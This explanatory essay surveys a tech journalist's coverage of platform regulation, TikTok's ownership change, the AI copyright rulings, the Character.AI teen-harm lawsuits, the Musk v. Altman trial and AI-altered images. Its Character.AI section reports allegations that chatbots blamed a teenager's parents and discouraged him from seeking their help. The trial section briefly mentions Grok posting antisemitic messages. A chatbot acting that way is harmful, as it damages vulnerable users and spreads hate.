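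*Congress Passes Take It Down Act, Imposing New Burdens on Platforms* (Reddick, Rohol and Stoffel, 2025) reports that the Take It Down Act passed almost unanimously and that platforms had a year to set up a removal process. Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. Robertson also defended her argument on The Verge's Decoder podcast.

### TikTok's new owners

Robertson applied similar reasoning to TikTok after ByteDance handed its US business to a new joint venture in January 2026. Many users were alarmed that the app's terms mentioned collecting data on their immigration status and sexual orientation. On The Vergecast's *Truth and AI in Minneapolis* (2026), host Pierce pointed out that this wording wasn't new, although the terms now allowed TikTok to collect more precise locations.

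Robertson supported people who read the terms closely, but said they were right to worry more about the owners. She argued that outsiders had little more than TikTok's word on how it used data, and the new algorithm wasn't yet running. She also thought TikTok would face no "meaningful consequences" if it abused users' trust. Users therefore depended heavily on the owners' good faith, which she doubted. Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle was one of the main investors, was close to Trump, and she said people in Ellison's circles were very keen on government censorship.

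Her worst case was X, where she said Musk had gradually changed things behind the scenes. When Pierce asked whether TikTok would go the same way, Robertson said that was probably the most likely outcome. She could also imagine the owners holding back, either because a neutral service would make more money or because they feared going against public opinion.

By then, the new owners' company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, had promised to store American users' data in Oracle's US cloud, retrain the recommendation algorithm on that data and have outside experts audit its security. Oracle would also help review the source code. The venture would make its own moderation decisions under a seven-member board with an American majority, and publish transparency reports. These are substantial promises about data and foreign control, but the security standards the venture named wouldn't show whether the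 owners were favouring one side in politics, which was Robertson's main concern.

The comparison with X is debatable. Brown (2026), in *TikTok Users Say They're Being Censored After New Owners Were Announced*, argued that Musk could make decisions at X more or less alone, while nobody at the new TikTok could. The ownership figures support this, since Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment company MGX each hold 15 percent, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent. Brown also thought that openly suppressing political views would be bad for business. But several owners could give in to the same pressure from the White House, and Robertson thought it almost inevitable that the administration would try to have posts it disliked removed.

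The first accusations of censorship came within days, when videos about immigration raids and other political subjects appeared to get no views. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre. *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*, by Guinaudeau, Rutherford and colleagues, analysed more than 100,000 videos. It compared political posts with posts on subjects such as recipes and the Oscars, and found that both had fallen sharply at the time of the outage. Robertson had warned on the podcast that creators have "a huge incentive" to say someone is censoring them, and the accusations turned out to be weak.

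But the researchers couldn't rule out smaller changes. In New Hampshire Public Radio's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026), Guinaudeau said that TikTok could say almost anything about its algorithm "and we can't verify it". Robertson had called TikTok one of the most frustrating "black boxes" in social media and complained that platforms had gradually withdrawn the tools outsiders used to study them. She expected academics to be the most likely to detect any change.

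Four months after the takeover, Markey (2026), a Democratic senator who had opposed the original TikTok law, told the venture in a letter that it had disclosed little about its safeguards. ByteDance was still licensing its algorithm to the new company, and Oracle had once estimated that reviewing TikTok's two billion lines of code would take three years. Markey asked whether the retraining would cover the whole recommendation system and when it would happen. He mainly feared Chinese influence, while Robertson was mainly concerned about the politics of the American owners, but outsiders would need much the same access to check for either.

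## Reporting on artificial intelligence in the courts and in public life

Copyright was one of Robertson's first subjects at The Verge, and it became a central issue in AI law because companies train their models on huge collections of other people's work. The main American cases depend on fair use, which permits some uses of protected work without the owner's permission. Tech Brew's *Big Tech scores major wins in the battle over AI copyright* (2025) gives news reporting, research and parody as examples. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much of it the user took and the effect on its market. A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it makes something new out of the original.

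An AI company can face copyright claims for copying works to train a model, for keeping a library of pirated copies, and for text or pictures its model produces that closely resemble someone else's work. Fair use might excuse only the training, so a company can win on that question and still owe a great deal of money.

### The Anthropic and Meta rulings

Two federal judges in northern California ruled in the same week on whether training AI models on copyrighted books was fair use. Manatt's *Making Sense of the First Two Gen AI Fair Use Rulings* dates William Alsup's decision in Bartz v. Anthropic to 23 June 2025 and Vince Chhabria's in Kadrey v. Meta to 25 June. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and Meta, which makes the Llama models, had both downloaded pirated books in bulk. Anthropic later began buying printed books, tearing off the covers and scanning the pages.

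In *Meta and Anthropic cases make AI copyright even more complicated*, Robertson called the decisions "qualified victories" for the companies. Both judges thought training a language model was a transformative use of the books, and neither thought the authors had shown enough market harm to outweigh that. But she argued that the industry should worry about part of each ruling.

Alsup ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that Anthropic "stole the works for its central library" and might have to pay for the piracy. Robertson pointed out that buying books later didn't undo this, and in some ways made it worse by showing that Anthropic could have acquired them legally from the start. She expected the problem to spread, because nearly every big AI company was known or suspected to have trained on illegal downloads. A new company could avoid it by paying for its books,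 which she thought would be an extra cost but not necessarily a ruinous one.

Chhabria warned more broadly that AI could flood the market with songs, articles and books made in a fraction of the usual time, leaving people with much less reason to create their own. On that theory, training could be unlawful even if the model never copied a sentence, because it would still damage the market for the works it learned from. Meta won only because the 13 authors suing it hadn't made this case properly. Chhabria said his ruling "stands only for the proposition that these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments". Robertson joked that a written opinion can't convey "a wink and a nod", and read the ruling as an invitation to other authors to sue.

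Alsup rejected the same idea. He compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing works, and said copyright law doesn't protect authors from competition. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since schoolchildren could not produce books at the speed or scale Chhabria had in mind. The two judges, both in the same district, disagreed about what may be the most important question in these cases, and neither decision bound other courts.

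Neither ruling settled what happens when a model's output infringes copyright, or who would be liable. The authors suing Anthropic hadn't alleged infringing output. Those suing Meta had, but Chhabria found that Llama wouldn't reproduce more than about 50 words of any of their books. Robertson thought this gap mattered because generative AI products are "basically useless without output". She pointed to The New York Times's suit against OpenAI, which began partly over a claim that ChatGPT could reproduce long sections of the paper's articles, and to Disney's suit against the image generator Midjourney.

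The companies read the rulings more favourably than Robertson did. Anthropic welcomed Alsup's finding that training was transformative, and Meta called fair use vital to building the technology. They had good grounds, since both judges had considered the main legal argument for training and accepted much of it. But Robertson's caution was also reasonable, and fairly widely shared. Tech Policy Press described the Anthropic ruling as "extremely narrow", and Peters had made a similar point about Chhabria's decision in The Verge's news report, *Meta's AI copyright win comes with a warning about fair use*.

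Robertson was more sceptical of the argument that paying for training data would destroy the industry. Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, had said that requiring artists' permission would "basically kill" it. She called this extreme and increasingly dubious, given how many licensing deals AI companies were already making, including one with The Verge's parent company, Vox Media. Chhabria also rejected the argument. According to Publishers Weekly, he called the idea that adverse rulings would stop the technology "ridiculous" and expected the companies to find a way to pay. Robertson worried more about small and open source developers, who couldn't afford penalties as easily.

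She also doubted that licensing fees would solve the problem Chhabria had described. Artists working now might get some money, but the services would keep running, and the next generation would still face a "spam-filled landscape". She asked, without answering, whether copyright was the right tool for protecting them. Robertson also discussed the plaintiffs' failed arguments that week on The Vergecast, in the episode that The Verge introduced in *What Meta and Anthropic really won in court*.

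The piracy trial Robertson expected never took place. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. US law allows courts to award up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes, so losing at trial could in theory have cost Anthropic around $75 billion. The settlement supports Robertson's warning about piracy. It also supports her view that the biggest companies could survive the penalties, since Anthropic had raised $13 billion days earlier.

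But a settlement sets no precedent, and this one covered only Anthropic's past conduct and did not resolve claims about Claude's output. That November, a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. German law has no general fair use doctrine, though, so the decision is of little help in predicting how an American judge would rule.

### The suits against Character.AI

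Robertson had already covered another dispute over chatbot output, this one about alleged harm to teenagers rather than authors. Character.AI let people talk to chatbots that other users had customised, many based on fictional characters. According to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026), two former Google employees, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, founded the company in 2021. They returned to Google in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal.

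In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. A second suit followed in Texas that December, on behalf of a 17-year-old identified as J.F. and his family. In *Character.AI sued again over 'harmful' messages sent to teens*, Robertson (2024) reported the suit's claim that J.F. became anxious and depressed and began harming himself after he started using the service at 15. Screenshots in the suit showed bots blaming his parents and discouraging him from asking them for help.

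Most of the article relays the family's allegations, but Robertson also gives her own assessment of the legal strategy. The families argued that Character.AI had designed a defective product that encouraged compulsive use and lacked safeguards for users at risk. Robertson called this approach to online harms popular but "far from ironclad". The families also argued that a chatbot's maker is responsible for what the bot writes, whatever protection Section 230 gives websites. She described that theory as "mostly untested".

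She thought Character.AI was an especially obvious target because of its popularity with teenagers, its connections to Google and its permissive design. Its bots could make sexualised comments and, unlike ChatGPT, it didn't require parental consent for users over 13. Google told The Verge that the two companies were "completely separate" and that it had never had a role in designing Character.AI's models.

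Within days, Character.AI described a separate, more restrictive model for teenagers and promised parental controls and better warnings. The Verge's *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens* included a small test of the warnings. A bot that called itself a licensed therapist was still available, but it now carried a notice that it wasn't a real person or a licensed professional.

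The untested theory survived its first serious challenge in May 2025. According to *Are Character AI's chatbots protected speech?*, a Verge report, Judge Anne Conway let Garcia's suit go ahead and said she was "not prepared to hold that Character AI's output is speech". If the output had counted as protected speech, the First Amendment might have ended the case. Conway's decision was preliminary and left for later whether Character.AI had caused any harm.

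No jury answered that question in Garcia's case. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November, with a two-hour daily limit in the meantime. The company cited regulators' inquiries as part of the reason (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and others in Texas, Colorado and New York, as Feiner reported for The Verge in *Character.AI and Google settle teen suicide and self-harm suits*. ABC 17 News counted five cases in all. The companies didn't disclose the terms, and JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the parties in Florida had 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case.

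Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", so the lawsuits were probably only part of the cause. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's intellectual property. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) set a court hearing on the sale for 3 and 4 December. Before the hearing, a group of state attorneys general told the judge that any sale of the company's data had to address privacy and the protection of minors, according to Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*.

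The families' settlements left open how far a company is responsible for its chatbot's words. In a 2026 quick post, Robertson highlighted an early German decision that held Google responsible for false statements in its AI search summaries. The court reasoned that the summaries contain new statements rather than just pointing to other websites, as an ordinary search engine does. The families made a similar argument about Section 230, though in a different legal system and about a very different kind of harm.

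### Musk v. Altman

In spring 2026 Robertson helped cover the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk had co-founded as a nonprofit in 2015. Musk accused Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, of breaking a promise to keep it a nonprofit. Altman replied that Musk was trying to hobble a competitor to his own AI company, xAI. The Verge covered the testimony in a stream of short posts, many of them by Elizabeth Lopatto, Field, Robertson and Lawler.

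Robertson's posts on Musk's cross-examination mostly summarised the exchanges, but she often explained what a lawyer was trying to show. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, repeatedly asked Musk about the term sheet for its for-profit arm and whether a lawyer had set conditions on Musk's donations. Musk said he had not read the term sheet closely and that no lawyer had set conditions. Robertson wrote that the "apparent intended gist" was that Musk had set no clear terms for OpenAI to violate.

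She also reported Musk's testimony about when he first objected. He said he told Altman in 2020 that OpenAI looked "hypocritical" after its deal with Microsoft and should at least change its name. Altman reassured him, and Musk didn't sue then. When his own lawyer questioned him, Musk said he hadn't had a basis for suing earlier.

Some of her posts used drier humor. She wrote in one headline that Musk's "robot army definitely will not kill you", after he explained for a second time that he hadn't meant a military one. She and Lopatto both posted in their shared stream when Savitt began hinting at xAI's safety record. Robertson suggested that "MechaHitler" might be a bad look for an "AI safety defender". xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself MechaHitler in 2025 while posting antisemitic messages.

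Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for Musk on 4 May. Robertson reported that Russell began with AI's benefits, including self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and then turned to its risks. Robertson's post *Individual vs. systemic risk* distinguishes the harms Russell thought AI could do to individuals from those it could do to society as a whole.

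Russell's examples of individual risk were algorithmic discrimination, which he said was "much more widespread" than people expect, and chatbots that reinforce a user's delusions. His main example of systemic risk was large-scale job losses. He said computer science students were already having trouble finding work and that he expected this to get worse. OpenAI's lawyer objected that he was speculating. Russell also warned that people could use AI for cyberattacks, and mentioned Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model, but the judge struck that from the record as outside the scope of his testimony.

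Robertson thought Russell's claims had little to do with OpenAI. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had already warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by AI's dangers. It also reported Russell's view that the "winner-take-all" struggle over AI itself threatened humanity. That argument was more relevant to the case, since Musk said OpenAI had abandoned its mission in pursuit of profit, but a dangerous race among companies wouldn't prove that OpenAI had broken a promise to him. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* concluded, much as Robertson did, that the testimony gave jurors a serious account of the risks but didn't show that OpenAI had breached a specific commitment.

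The jury sided with OpenAI later that month after less than two hours of deliberation. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported the defence's argument that Musk knew about and supported plans for a for-profit subsidiary, but sued only after the statute of limitations had run out. The exchanges about 2020 therefore mattered more than Russell's testimony. Musk said he would appeal.

The Verge disclosed in its coverage of OpenAI that Vox Media, which still owned the site during the trial, had a content deal with OpenAI. Readers had good reason to know about the deal because Robertson's sharpest jokes were about OpenAI's opponent, but there is no sign that it influenced her coverage. She reported damaging testimony from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who said the board had fired Altman in 2023 over a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and candour. Robertson added that this matched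 the testimony of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief.

Robertson doesn't directly say in her trial posts, copyright analysis or Character.AI report whether she thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Musk told the court that in the worst case "AI kills us all". In April 2026 she and T.C. Sottek published a piece in The Verge whose title presents it as a translation of a manifesto from Palantir, a data analysis company, "for actual human beings". The title suggests impatience with how the company presents itself, but not a position on extinction.

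### AI-altered images from Minneapolis

Robertson has said more about how AI affects what people believe. On 24 January 2026, federal immigration agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, and bystanders filmed his death from several angles. Three days later, Robertson and host David Pierce discussed the images on The Vergecast.

Pierce worried that people could now alter evidence almost as soon as it appeared. Robertson agreed that AI had made reporters' work harder, and mentioned a supposed whistleblower from a food delivery company who had used AI to fake an internal document. But she thought that people used to checking where an image came from and how it spread could often still tell what was real. In Minneapolis, they had several videos to compare. A video would go up, she said, and "then you wait for the second and third and fourth angle".

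She also noted that the Trump administration's first responses hadn't depended on AI. After Good's death, the White House relied on one selective camera angle. After Pretti's death, officials circulated a picture of a gun they said they had taken from him. Both images could mislead people unaltered, so a tool for detecting AI would not have helped.

Many of the AI-altered images came instead from people who at least claimed to be helping. They ran blurry frames through AI tools to "enhance" them, as others had done with pictures of the man accused of killing the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Pierce described one widely shared image of Pretti falling among three agents. The AI had replaced one agent's head with a hand, and Pretti appeared to be holding a gun. According to Pierce, the video showed that agents had disarmed him before they shot him.

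Such a tool can't recover detail that the camera never captured. It fills the gaps with whatever its training makes most likely, so a dark smudge in the hand of a man surrounded by armed agents may well become a weapon. Robertson called AI a "stereotype machine" because it supplies the most plausible version of a story, which is often a stereotype. She complained that people had known about the problem for years but that nobody in a position to fix it had taken it seriously enough. In 2020, a research tool called PULSE had already turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into the face of a white man.

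Robertson made a related complaint about AI writing in a post on a short story that Altman had published. She wrote that the story, like much AI text, "scans well without exactly adding up". A plausible AI-generated picture of a shooting can do more harm than such a story because it can change who people think was to blame.

Pierce objected that most people, unlike reporters, "drop into a story like this somewhere in the middle", after the altered version has spread, and that tracing it back to the original video is harder than ever. Robertson agreed. Her claim had been about people with practice at checking images, and she had watched much of the Minneapolis footage as it appeared. She said that she had been watching videos like these for a very long time, and that it was "probably not good for other people to do".
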